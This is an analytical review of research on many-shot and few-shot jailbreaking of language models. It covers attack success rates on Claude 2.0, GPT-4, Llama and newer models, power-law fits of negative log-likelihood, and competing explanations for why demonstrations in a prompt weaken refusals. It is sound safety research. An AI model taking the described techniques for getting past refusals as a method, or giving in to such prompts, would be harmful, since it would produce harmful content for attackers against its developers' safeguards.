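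On Llama, the effect completely outweighed the harmful examples. With 64 examples, a quarter of them harmful, Llama's compliance was 10.5 points lower than with no examples. Dai and Patel attribute this to ordinary helpful exchanges reinforcing the model's role as a helpful and harmless assistant. They suggest testing whether developers could use such exchanges as a defence.

A model's training also affected its response to harmless examples. An intermediate version of OLMo, trained only to imitate good answers, complied with more harmful requests when given more harmless examples. The effect disappeared after the next stage, in which OLMo learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Dai and Patel had intermediate versions of only this model, so the same stage may not have the same effect in other models.

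A model can copy the format of the examples and still refuse the request. In another experiment, every example answer began with the word "Answer:", and half of the 64 examples were harmful. Llama copied the word into 86.9% of its refusals, while Gemma almost never did.

Evidence on commercial models is thinner. In *OpenRT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 37 attacks, including Wei and colleagues' method, on 20 models. They report that fixed, template-based attacks often succeeded less than 20% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, while some attacks that adapt over several turns exceeded 90% even on advanced models. A reusable list of demonstrations is a fixed attack, so its success rate on those three models was probably low, but the 20% figure covers a broad group of attacks, not few-shot attacks specifically.

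A few-shot attack in *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) succeeded on 24% of HarmBench requests against GPT-5.4. The same examples written as plain questions and answers never succeeded in the study's tests on OpenAI models. That result is consistent with the low success rates for fixed attacks in *OpenRT*, but models that resist plain demonstrations can still be vulnerable to other attacks built from a few examples. Both studies date from the first half of 2026, and OpenAI has released newer models since.

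## How the effect grows with hundreds of examples

The few-shot studies used at most about twenty demonstrations. In *Many-shot jailbreaking*, Anthropic tested up to 256 and looked for a formula to describe how the effect grows. Before publishing, Anthropic told other AI developers about the problem in confidence and added some defences to its own systems.

### Policy violations, personality questions and insults

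Anthropic ran most of the experiments on Claude 2.0, in three settings. The first used questions that break the usage policies of the large AI companies. A model without safety training wrote about 10,000 of them, and the researchers checked 200 from each of four categories by hand. Harmful answers in this setting are prose, from one sentence to several paragraphs long.

The second setting used yes-or-no questions that probe for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, so a one-word answer shows whether the model has taken on the trait. The third used harmless questions, such as one about Cantonese opera, and the attack succeeded if the model insulted the person asking. Models aren't trained to refuse such questions, so this setting tests whether examples can override a model's trained politeness, which is a weaker kind of jailbreak than overriding a refusal.

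Anthropic measured the share of responses that were harmful and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a harmful answer, which can show a change long before the model gives a harmful answer. For the policy-breaking questions, Claude 2.0 itself classified the responses using about a dozen labelled examples, and its labels matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 responses.

### Success rates on Claude 2.0

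The table shows how often Claude 2.0 gave a harmful response to the policy-breaking questions.

| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
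| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The paper mentions samples of 512 questions per category, but every figure here is a multiple of 1/256, so each probably comes from 256 responses. If so, the 95% Wilson interval for the highest figure is 67% to 78%, and a reported rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%.

With eight demonstrations or fewer, the model gave at most three harmful responses in 256. These low counts also suggest that the judge rarely raises false alarms, since otherwise it would have flagged more of the many ordinary refusals. They are weaker evidence of its accuracy on the longest prompts, where the responses may have looked different.

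Anthropic saw no plateau with prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens. The average rate across the four categories supports this, rising from 29% at 64 demonstrations to 46% at 128 and 59% at 205. The last step is only about two-thirds of a doubling, so the average rose at least as fast per doubling at the end as before. Discrimination may be an exception, since its rate rose 31 points between 64 and 128 demonstrations but only three points between 128 and 205.

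According to Anthropic, five demonstrations do not work at all on Claude 2.0 and 256 work consistently. The model insulted people more than half the time after about eight demonstrations and more than 90% of the time after 256. On the personality questions, it gave the undesirable answer almost every time with more than 128 demonstrations. But "consistently" overstates the results on the policy-breaking questions, since with 205 demonstrations the model still gave no harmful response to 61% of the violent or hateful ones.

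### The power law

A success rate says little when almost every attempt fails. From the first rows of the table, nobody could tell whether eight demonstrations had brought the model any closer to complying than four had. For the second measure, Anthropic took a harmful answer that it already had for each test question and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly that answer. The NLL is minus the logarithm of this probability, averaged over the questions. It fell steadily as the number of demonstrations rose, and followed the formula

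NLL = *C* × *n*^(−*α*) + *K*

where *n* is the number of demonstrations. The constant *C* sets the starting level. If *K* is zero, *C* is simply the NLL after one demonstration. The exponent *α* sets the rate of decline, because each doubling of *n* multiplies the first term by 2^(−*α*). *K* is a floor that the NLL approaches but never passes, however many demonstrations the prompt contains.

With *K* = 0, taking logarithms of both sides gives

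log NLL = log *C* − *α* log *n*

which is a straight line on a log-log plot. Its intercept is log *C* and its slope is −*α*. In descriptions of these results, a "steeper slope" means a larger *α*. If *K* is above zero, the line bends and levels off.

Anthropic describes the intercept as a measure of how likely the harmful answer is with no demonstrations at all. That is only approximately right, since the formula gives an infinite NLL at *n* = 0. An appendix offers a variant without this defect:

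NLL = *C* × (1 + *n*/*n*_c)^(−*α*) + *K*

The NLL hardly changes while *n* is far below the constant *n*_c, and roughly follows the original power law once *n* is far above it. The variant described one set of personality results well even at small *n*. Anthropic notes that it might fit better only because it has an extra constant.

The NLL also followed power laws on six question-answering tests unrelated to safety, which may help explain why the attack works.

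### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that *C* = 10, *α* = 0.3 and *K* = 0. These constants are made up. The probability is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of minus the NLL.

| Demonstrations | NLL | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 8 | 5.4 | 0.5% |
| 32 | 3.5 | 2.9% |
| 128 | 2.3 | 9.7% |
| 256 | 1.9 | 15% |
| 1,024 | 1.25 | 29% |

Each doubling of the number of demonstrations lowers the NLL by about 19%. The probability of a harmful response rises from one in 22,000 to one in 200 over the first eight demonstrations, an increase that a test with 100 questions would probably miss. Most of the visible rise comes later, so an attack can seem to do nothing for a while and then suddenly start to work, even though the same smooth formula applies throughout. Measuring NLL lets a developer see the trend before the first harmful response appears.

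The constants have very different effects on how many demonstrations an attack needs. Doubling *C* to 20 multiplies the number needed to reach any given probability by about ten. Reducing *α* from 0.3 to 0.1 instead raises the number needed for a 15% probability from 256 to 256³, or nearly 17 million. The difference matters for defences because the safety training that Anthropic tried raised *C* and left *α* largely unchanged.

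*K* matters most when predicting the effect of very long prompts, but it is hard to estimate from short ones. Take a second invented model with *C* = 9.5, *α* = 0.33 and *K* = 0.5. Like the first model, it has an NLL of 10 after one demonstration and 3.5 after 32. After 256, its NLL is 2.0, compared with 1.9 for the first model, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. Yet as more demonstrations are added, the first model's probability approaches 100%, while the second's never passes 61%. A good fit over a few hundred demonstrations is therefore weak evidence about the effect of tens of thousands.

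### From NLL to harmful responses

The probabilities in the example are not success rates, for two reasons. The first is that averaging logarithms gives a geometric mean, which a single very small value can greatly reduce. Suppose a model gives the harmful answer to one question 90% of the time and to another 0.1% of the time. The ordinary average is about 45%, but the geometric mean is the square root of 0.9 × 0.001, or 3%. A reader who converted the average NLL into a probability would conclude that the model almost never complies, when it nearly always complies with one of the two requests.

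The second reason is that the NLL measures the probability of one exact answer. This makes little difference for a yes-or-no question, since there is only one word to get right. For prose, Anthropic added up the NLL of every token in the answer, and the totals for the policy-breaking questions were roughly 400 to 560 with one to 64 demonstrations in the prompt. An NLL of 400 corresponds to a probability with 173 zeros after the decimal point. Claude 2.0 still gave harmful responses to about a third of the questions in three of the four categories at 64 demonstrations, because a harmful answer can be worded in countless ways and the NLL covers only one.

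Those totals also make the power law harder to verify for prose. A fall from 560 to 400 over 64 demonstrations would imply an exponent of about 0.08 if *K* is zero, much smaller than the 0.3 in the invented example. Over such a narrow range, many other falling curves would also look straight on a log-log plot. The personality questions are a better test of the formula because the NLL on them fell by several orders of magnitude.

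The smoothness of the lines also makes the evidence look slightly stronger than it is. To save computation, Anthropic measured the NLL of every answer in a long prompt in one pass, so the points for different numbers of demonstrations come largely from the same questions and answers. Anthropic chose this method to reduce random variation between the points, although it introduces some bias. The trend is easier to see as a result, but the points don't confirm it independently.

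### Subject, size and format

Wei and colleagues found that a few demonstrations could weaken refusals on unrelated subjects. Anthropic's larger experiment shows that this effect depends on how varied the demonstrations are. When all the demonstrations came from one other subject, the attack failed on questions about deception. When they came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as when deception was included. The other categories mostly showed the same pattern, though leaving out the target subject usually made the attack somewhat less successful. One explanation is that the model learns to comply only on the subject of the examples unless they are varied enough to teach it to comply in general.

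Anthropic attacked five models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. The attack's effect grew faster with more demonstrations in the larger models, which needed fewer demonstrations to reach the same probability of a harmful answer. Anthropic found this worrying because larger models can also do more harm. The suggested explanation is that larger models learn better from examples of any kind.

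Another result in the same paper complicates that explanation. Using an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters (weights), Anthropic fitted a formula with two terms, one for the number of demonstrations *n* and one for the number of parameters *N*:

NLL = *C*ₙ(1 + *n*/*n*_c)^(−*α*ₙ) + *C*_N(1 + *N*/*N*_c)^(−*α*_N)

In this formula, the exponent *α*ₙ is the same for every model. Model size affects only the second term, which replaces the floor *K*. The formula fitted two ordinary tests well, one on common misconceptions and one on school mathematics, but it did not fit the psychopathy questions.

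The two findings can be partly reconciled. On a log-log plot, the slope at any point is

slope = −*α* × (NLL − *K*) / NLL

so a model with a higher floor has a flatter line even if its *α* is the same. Small models may look like slower learners only because more of their NLL is beyond the reach of any number of examples. For an attacker the distinction hardly matters, since the larger model needs fewer demonstrations either way. For anyone using the slope to explain the attack, it does matter.

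On the insults test, changing the layout of the invented dialogue moved the intercept substantially but left the slope almost unchanged. A filter that recognizes only the usual layout would therefore do little to change the underlying trend.

### Strength of the evidence

Anthropic compared Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. It left out Google's models because they did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate negative log-likelihood (NLL). After enough demonstrations, all five models gave the psychopathic answer nearly every time, and each model's NLL followed a straight line on the log-log plot.

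This comparison used only the yes-or-no personality questions. To give the answers the attacker wants, a model has to pick up one simple rule and apply it in one word. GPT-4's answers to such questions are poor evidence that it would have written several paragraphs of harmful instructions. The study's evidence on harmful prose comes from Claude 2.0 and smaller related models. The abstract's claim of success on "the most widely used state-of-the-art closed-weight models" is accurate only if the personality questions count as jailbreaks.

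The paper also includes a replication on 200 HarmBench requests, again with Claude 2.0. With 128 demonstrations, the attack succeeded on 31% of them. The best other attack in HarmBench's published results for that model had a 2% success rate. The gap is too large to be sampling error, since the 95% intervals are about 25% to 38% and 1% to 5%.

Anthropic judged the new attack with GPT-4 instead of HarmBench's own classifier, but this probably didn't favour the attack. The two judges agreed on 91% of a large sample, and in most of the remaining cases only the HarmBench classifier called the response harmful. A different part of the same team ran this experiment with separate code, which guards against programming errors. But the researchers call it an unofficial replication, and it isn't independent.

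Anthropic published no error bars and released neither code nor data for the main experiments. In the paper's checklist, the researchers argue that a trend across many datasets is more informative than a precise result on one. That is reasonable for the direction of the effect but less so for the exponents, because claims such as "the slope did not change" depend on measuring the slope precisely.

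Ackerman and Panickssery found the same power-law relationship in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used 100 test questions from each dataset and raised the number of demonstrations from zero to 48 in steps of two. The attack was generally ineffective with four demonstrations, but the model was highly susceptible with 48. Unlike Anthropic, they divided the NLL by the length of the answer and reported confidence intervals for the slopes.

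Two things limit this confirmation. Panickssery also worked on the Anthropic study, and one of the datasets came from that study. The experiment also supports the law only for dozens of examples, not hundreds, because 48 demonstrations filled most of the 8,192 tokens available in the set-up.

Other formulas may describe the data as well. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to success rates on models that accept both images and text. The curve's inputs include the number of harmful demonstrations, their share of all demonstrations and the number of harmful categories they cover. After being fitted to some combinations of these factors, the curve accurately predicted success rates for combinations the researchers had held back. This is a stricter test than fitting a line to all the points, and Anthropic's study reports no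 similar test. The two formulas do not necessarily conflict, since a power law in NLL also produces an S-shaped curve when converted into probabilities and plotted against the logarithm of *n*.

### Models released since 2024

Later results vary too much for one figure to describe newer models. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured undefended models to test a defence. On HarmBench requests, the attack succeeded 10.2% of the time on GPT-4o and 10.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 63.5% and 39.5% on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Across developers, bigger models are therefore not always easier to attack, presumably because safety training differs as well as size.

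The demonstrations may account for little of the 10% figures. In Wei and colleagues' study, the original GPT-4 complied with 11% of HarmBench requests without demonstrations or any other attack. The comparison is loose because the models and judges were different.

The number of demonstrations behind these rates is also unclear. The caption of the main table in Chen and colleagues' paper gives 32 for every model, but according to the text, Llama reached 63.5% at 64 demonstrations, and Qwen rose from 22% at 32 to 39.5% at 256. The text also gives results at 256 demonstrations for Gemini 2.5 Flash (10.7%) and DeepSeek-V3 (12.1%). Both had risen from lower levels but were still far below Claude 2.0's average of 59% at 205.

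The attack's success rate on Llama peaked at 64 demonstrations, although the tests continued to 256. More demonstrations therefore don't always steadily increase success, at least when measured by the share of harmful responses. Dai and Patel also found that GPT-OSS-20B's compliance hardly changed with up to 128 examples. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) found large differences between models within the Llama and Qwen families.

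He and Li (2026) suggest in *For Research Purpose Only* that existing long-prompt attacks may no longer work on the most advanced models, though a different long-context attack succeeded on three of them. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a broader set of tests, gives some indirect evidence about models from mid-2026. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. Its testers found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These results cover jailbreaks in general, and a many-shot attack that worked half the time would not count as universal.

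System cards, the safety reports developers publish with new models, may not report many-shot results separately. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests, and behaviour in longer conversations similar to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. Its card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports slightly worse results than for recent Claude models on single requests, and about the same results as for Mythos 5 in longer conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has a section on jailbreaks, but its table of contents lists no separate test for many-shot prompts.

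Results on long conversations are a poor substitute for a many-shot test. In an ordinary conversation, the model writes its own earlier replies, so any refusals become part of what it reads next. In a many-shot prompt, the attacker writes all the earlier replies, and all of them show the model complying. A model could therefore do well in long conversations and still fail a many-shot test. A developer could show whether a given model resists many-shot attacks by publishing attack success rates at several prompt lengths, along with the rate for the same requests without demonstrations.

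## Why examples in a prompt weaken refusals

Success rates show that demonstrations can weaken refusals, but not how. Researchers have proposed four main explanations. The model may infer from the examples what kind of assistant is writing. The examples may change the model's processing much as further training on them would. Components of the model that copy patterns from earlier text may reproduce the pattern of compliance. Or the prompt's length may weaken refusals, regardless of its content.

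### Inferring who is writing

Language models learn from text by many kinds of writer, and the earlier part of a document is good evidence of who is writing the rest. If an advice columnist has given ten reckless answers, the eleventh will probably be reckless too. Wei and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. They treat a model's output as a mixture of two parts:

*P* = *λP*_H + (1 − *λ*)*P*_S

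The probability *P* that the model gives to a piece of text is a weighted average of *P*_H and *P*_S. *P*_H is the probability the text would have if the model wrote only harmful answers, and *P*_S is the probability if it wrote only safe ones. The weight on *P*_H is *λ*, a number between 0 and 1. Safety training makes *λ* small, but Wei and colleagues assume that it never reaches zero.

Each harmful demonstration is evidence that the harmful part is writing. Suppose the harmful part is at least *e*^*Δ* times as likely as the safe part to give the answer in a demonstration. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, one demonstration then multiplies the odds in favour of the harmful part by at least *e*^*Δ*, and *k* demonstrations multiply them by at least *e*^(*kΔ*). From this, Wei and colleagues derive a number of demonstrations that is sure to be enough:

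*k* ≥ (1/*Δ*) × (ln 2 + ln(1/*λ*) + ln(1/*ε*))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *Δ* measures how clearly a single answer distinguishes the two parts. Each answer has a harmfulness score between 0 and 1. With *k* demonstrations in the prompt, the model's average score comes within *ε* of the harmful part's. For safe demonstrations, 1 − *λ* replaces *λ* in the formula, and the average score comes within *ε* of the safe part's.

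With the invented values *Δ* = 1, *ε* = 0.1 and *λ* = 0.001, the three logarithms are 0.69, 6.91 and 2.30. They add up to 9.9, so ten harmful examples are enough. For safe examples, the middle term is practically zero and the total is just under 3, so three are enough. Wei and colleagues saw the same asymmetry in their experiments, using up to twenty harmful demonstrations to attack a model but only one or two refusals to defend it.

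Comparing ten with three is misleading, however, because the theorem gives a sufficient number of examples, which here is far more than necessary. A model with *λ* = 0.001 is already within 0.001 of the safe part before it sees any examples, so it needs none. It is more useful to ask how many safe examples would undo ten harmful ones. If each example changes the odds by a factor of exactly *e*, ten safe examples cancel the harmful ones completely, but six are enough to bring the score back within 0.1 of the safe part's.

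The formula also implies that safety training can delay the attack but not prevent it. Making *λ* a thousand times smaller raises the sufficient number of harmful examples only from 10 to 17. Anthropic cites a more general theoretical result from 2023 by Wolf and colleagues, which says that if models do Bayesian inference on their context, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour they are capable of.

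There is some direct evidence that models use context to identify who is speaking. When Anthropic replaced the usual role labels in a dialogue with two unrelated words, the model's internal representations of those words gradually came to resemble those of the real labels, even when they were initially closer to those of the opposite roles. But this doesn't show that the model also infers what kind of assistant it is.

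### The assumption that context changes neither part

To prove the theorem, Wei and colleagues assume that earlier conversation doesn't change how either part answers a request. Each part would answer the same way after twenty examples as after none, so examples can only shift the weight between the safe part and the harmful part.

In Dai and Patel's experiment, the examples changed the wording of Llama's refusals as well as how often it refused. Most of the refusals began with the opening word of the example answers.

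The assumption also conflicts with Anthropic's finding that examples from a single category other than deception did not work on questions about deception. If a harmful answer on any subject is evidence for the same harmful part, the subject should not matter. In Dai and Patel's study, ordinary answers to harmless questions made Gemma and Llama less likely to comply with harmful requests but had no effect on OLMo. Under the assumption, they should have no effect on any model, since both parts would presumably give them.

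A mixture with more parts could explain these results. One part might comply only with requests on a particular subject, another might comply with every request, and a third might be helpful and harmless. But allowing more parts lets the theory explain more results after the fact, which makes it harder to test.

### Exponential convergence and the power law

The two-part mixture fits Wei and colleagues' AdvBench results for GPT-4 surprisingly well. With *λ* = 0.00012, *Δ* = 0.93 and a maximum success rate of 81%, it comes within two percentage points of all six published rates, from zero to twenty demonstrations. This is a weak test because the mixture has three adjustable constants and only six points to fit, three of them at or near zero.

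Anthropic's results for Claude 2.0 are a harder test because they extend to 205 demonstrations. In the simplest version of the mixture, each demonstration multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by the same factor. On the violent or hateful questions, the rate of harmful answers rose from 3.9% at 32 demonstrations to 13.7% at 64, so the odds grew by a factor of 3.9. At that pace, the rate would have reached about 98% at 205 demonstrations, but it reached 39%.

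This rules out a mixture with the same *λ* and *Δ* for every question and no maximum below 100%, but not the general idea. If the values differ between questions, the model will start to comply with some earlier than others, so the average will rise gradually even if the change on each question is abrupt. A low maximum would also slow the rise, although Anthropic saw no sign of a plateau.

The NLL results are also hard to reconcile with the simple mixture. In the invented example, the safe part's weight would fall to about 4% after ten demonstrations and 0.0002% after twenty. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.3 and no floor, the NLL falls by only 19% each time the number of demonstrations doubles. On a log-log plot, an exponential decline gets steeper until it reaches a floor, but Anthropic's lines for the personality questions were straight over several orders of magnitude.

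Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared the two kinds of curve directly. For two possible tasks, their Bayesian formula for the probability of the next example is

*p*(*n*) = [ *ρ*₊*P*₊^(*κn*+1) + *ρ*₋*P*₋^(*κn*+1) ] / [ *ρ*₊*P*₊^(*κn*) + *ρ*₋*P*₋^(*κn*) ]

where *n* is the number of examples so far. The model gives each example the probability *P*₊ under the task the examples come from and *P*₋ under the alternative. *ρ*₊ and *ρ*₋ are the weights it gives the two tasks at the start, known as priors. The constant *κ* (*K* in the paper) lets each example count as more or less than one piece of evidence. The quantity *κ* ln(*P*₊/*P*₋) does the same job as *Δ* in Wei and colleagues' theorem, so convergence is still exponential.

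Arora and colleagues fitted this Bayesian curve and three others to results from seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The tests covered reasoning, personality questions and a many-shot version of HarmBench. The average error, relative to the mean of the data, was 0.163 for the Bayesian curve, 0.168 for the power law, 0.164 for Anthropic's variant of it and 0.160 for a logistic curve. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

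An exponential curve can fit this well partly because Arora and colleagues measured errors in probabilities, not NLL. Probabilities of 99% and 99.9% differ by less than a point, but their NLLs differ by a factor of ten. In that range, the two laws can predict very different NLLs with almost no effect on the measured error. The comparison shows that a Bayesian curve can describe how probabilities rise, but it doesn't overturn Anthropic's finding about the shape of the NLL curve.

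In one experiment, the Bayesian curve predicted the effect of longer prompts better than the power law did. Arora and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial sequences, fitted each curve to the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest. The error was 0.049 for the Bayesian curve and 0.062 for the power law. It is uncertain whether this advantage carries over to real jailbreaks, because the artificial sequences contained nothing like a refusal.

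Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In their fits, the tuned model had lower priors for unsafe behaviour, but the weight on that behaviour still approached its maximum with enough examples. They conclude that tuning changes how likely the model is to start behaving unsafely but doesn't remove its ability to do so. This agrees with other evidence that refusal training leaves knowledge in place.

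That conclusion rests on one pair of models and on interpreting the constants in a formula that fits no better than the alternatives. The results on artificial data are less clear, because training on pairs of preferred and dispreferred text changed the probabilities within each task as well as the priors, and all four curves fitted worse as that training went on. Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

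### Examples as temporary training

Fine-tuning a model on harmful answers changes its weights in small steps. Each step follows the gradient, the direction that raises the probability of those answers fastest. Chen and colleagues argue that harmful demonstrations in a prompt have a similar effect while they remain in the context, even though the weights don't change.

Part of the argument is simple algebra. Suppose a layer of the model multiplies its input, a list of numbers *a*, by a table of weights *W*. Examples earlier in the prompt change the input by an amount *d*, so the output becomes *W*(*a* + *d*). The layer would give exactly the same output if the input stayed at *a* and the weights changed to

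*W* + (*Wd*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

where *a*ᵀ is *a* written as a row and ‖*a*‖ is its length. In this sense, context is equivalent to a temporary change in the weights.

The equivalence holds for any context, including a shopping list or random words. It doesn't show that the temporary change is the one that fine-tuning on the examples would produce. To make that connection, Chen and colleagues define the model's altered internal activity as the activity that would follow a gradient step on the harmful examples. They then approximate the shift as

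Δ*Z* ≈ −(*η*/*N*) × Σᵢ ∇*Z* · ∇*L*ᵢ

*Z* is the model's internal activity on the final request, *N* is the number of examples, *η* is the step size, *L*ᵢ is the NLL of the *i*th harmful answer, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Chen and colleagues say this proves the equivalence, but their definition already assumes it.

The formula is a first-order approximation, which keeps only the part of the change proportional to *η*. This works for small steps, but turning a refusal into compliance may take a larger one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation does not capture every detail of the model's architecture or safety training.

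The account also doesn't clearly explain the effect of adding more examples. Chen and colleagues sum the gradients of all the examples in their formula for real fine-tuning, but average them in the formula above. Averaging gives a hundred examples that all push the model in the same direction no more effect than one, while summing makes the shift grow in proportion to the number of examples. Neither version alone produces the steady but slowing growth of the power law.

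### A harmful request drifting towards the harmless region

The same paper's experiment is more informative than its proof. Chen and colleagues put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before a fixed harmful request and recorded the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the last token. They plotted this activity using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. They chose two such directions using separate harmful and harmless prompts without demonstrations.

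With one demonstration, most of the points lay in the region of harmful prompts. Each increase in the number of demonstrations moved the points closer to the harmless region, and with 16 they were all on the harmless side. This happened in both models, so the demonstrations changed something related to the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

The drift in the plot does not establish implicit fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, and a two-dimensional plot discards most of that information, so shifts in quite different directions can look the same. The demonstrations also all had the same format, and the comparison had no control prompts of equal length with harmless examples, so some of the drift could come from the prompt's format or length. A direct test would fine-tune a copy of the model on the same examples and compare the resulting shift with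 the one the prompt produces, but Chen and colleagues rely on the formula and the plot.

The models may still have recognized the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarized in *Minionese*, located the harm signal at the end of the instruction and the refusal signal at the tokens that follow it. Activity at the last token could therefore reflect a weaker refusal signal while the harm signal remained intact. *Minionese* also cites Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found that many directions can control refusal, which is another reason not to rely on a flat plot.

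To show that the drift causes compliance, researchers would have to change it directly. Adding the same shift to a request without demonstrations should make the model comply, and removing it from a many-shot prompt should restore the refusal. Arditi and colleagues used this kind of intervention to show that an internal direction controls refusal. Chen and colleagues derive a successful defence from their account, but its success doesn't show that the drift causes compliance, because adding an example of a refusal should also help if the model infers who is writing or copies patterns.

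### Circuits that copy patterns

Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. One kind, called an induction head, finds earlier occurrences of the current token and copies what came next. If a text has mentioned "Marie Curie" and then repeats "Marie", the head makes "Curie" more likely. More abstract induction heads might copy the pattern of a harmful question followed by a helpful answer.

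Anthropic worked out what a highly simplified model of this kind would do. Its early layers compress each demonstration into a list of numbers stored at its last token. A single attention head averages these lists, and the remaining layers produce an answer using only that average and the final question.

The random error in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* as the number of demonstrations *n* grows, just as an opinion poll's error shrinks with more respondents. Positive and negative errors largely cancel, leaving an effect on the average success rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. The success rate therefore approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1. Attention to the prompt's first token also produces a 1/*n* effect, because that token's share of attention shrinks as demonstrations accumulate.

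The exponent of 1 does not match Claude 2.0's success rates. If the gap to the limit shrinks as 1/*n*, the success rate should rise about a tenth as much from 64 to 205 demonstrations as from 8 to 64. Averaged over Anthropic's four categories, the two rises were almost equal, at 30 and 28 percentage points. The derivation applies only when *n* is large, so eight demonstrations may be too few for a fair test. A fairer test starts from 64 and compares the rise from 64 to 128 with the rise from 128 to 205. The second rise, as a fraction of the first, was still about twice what the simplified model predicts.

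The simplified model also gives the same exponent for every task and model size, but Anthropic measured larger exponents in larger Claude models. Different floors could explain some of that variation. Anthropic presents the calculation as an illustration of how attention could produce a power law and leaves testing the mechanism to future work.

Arora and colleagues go further and argue that the simplified model must be wrong, because curves that level off at both ends fit real models better, while a pure power law levels off only at large *n*. This objection is too strong, because the improvement in their own data is small and mostly not statistically significant, and Anthropic's derivation doesn't cover small *n*, where the curves differ.

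The best evidence for pattern copying is still indirect. Harmless question-answering tasks follow power laws, as jailbreaks do, which suggests that jailbreaks work through the same mechanism as ordinary learning from examples. If so, Anthropic notes, it may be hard to block the attack without damaging the model's useful ability to learn from examples.

### The length of the prompt

Adding harmful examples to a prompt also makes it longer, so most many-shot experiments change both at once. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* tried to separate the two effects. It tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on 50 harmful requests with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, repeating each test with five random orderings of the examples. GPT-4o judged the responses.

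The success rate depended mainly on the number of tokens in the prompt, and changed little whether the longest prompts contained 128, 512 or 2,048 examples. The subject of the examples made no consistent difference either, whereas Anthropic had found that the attack could fail when the examples covered a narrow range of subjects. The researchers suggest this may be because they used public datasets, while Anthropic generated new examples.

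Whether the examples were harmful mattered no more than their subject. Harmless questions and answers weakened refusals about as much as harmful ones, and more on the Llama models. Continuous prose and meaningless filler also weakened refusals, and did so more than harmful examples on the Llama 3.1 models. If this holds generally, none of the other three explanations can be the main one, because filler contains no pattern of compliance for a model to learn.

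These comparisons can't establish that the content of the examples is unimportant when the examples are the whole attack, because every comparison began with an instruction intended to make the model misbehave. In preliminary tests with a harmless instruction, the models mostly resisted, although success rates rose again near the maximum length. The filler may therefore have weakened refusals only in combination with the malicious instruction.

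Dai and Patel found the opposite in one of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B, whose compliance depended on the proportion of harmful examples. The content of the examples therefore matters in at least some many-shot prompts. Their prompts had at most 128 examples, though, so length could still have a separate effect in much longer prompts.

Training may also explain some of the disagreement. Before instruction tuning, Llama-3.1-8B was more vulnerable to harmful examples than to harmless ones, as the other explanations predict. After tuning, it was less vulnerable to the harmful ones and more vulnerable to the harmless ones. According to *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Meta reported that fine-tuning made Llama 3.1 more resistant to many-shot jailbreaks. That training may have reduced the effect of harmful patterns without fixing whatever goes wrong in long prompts.

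The study also tested only 50 requests, so a success rate can be off by about 13 percentage points either way. Repeating the test with the examples in a different order does not reduce that uncertainty. The researchers acknowledge that they did not examine the models' internals closely enough to say how length would cause the effect.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Some of the four explanations are compatible. Bayesian inference describes what a model computes, and attention heads might carry out that computation, with effects that might also resemble a gradient step. The length explanation is easier to separate from the rest because it predicts that long prompts weaken refusals even without harmful examples.

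A good experiment would use an open-weight model and a fixed prompt length, with no malicious instruction. It would vary the number of harmful demonstrations and fill the remaining space with harmless exchanges, ordinary prose or random tokens. If only length matters, every version should weaken refusals equally. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), a study of models that use tools to carry out tasks, takes a similar approach. It compares random tokens, unrelated text, text on the same subject as the task, and a mixture of harmful and harmless tasks. The researchers were careful with the same-subject text because material about fraud or hate speech might itself make a model more likely to refuse.

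The filler would also help distinguish simple averaging from the two-part mixture. Suppose one prompt contains 16 harmful and 16 harmless exchanges, and another contains the same 16 harmful exchanges and an equal amount of filler prose. An attention head that averages over all the exchanges would give the harmful ones only half the weight in the first prompt, so the attack should be weaker there. In Wei and colleagues' mixture, the harmless exchanges provide no evidence, so the two prompts should work equally well. A mixture with a third part that is helpful and harmless could also predict a weaker attack in the first prompt, so this test could reject the two-part version but not inference in general.

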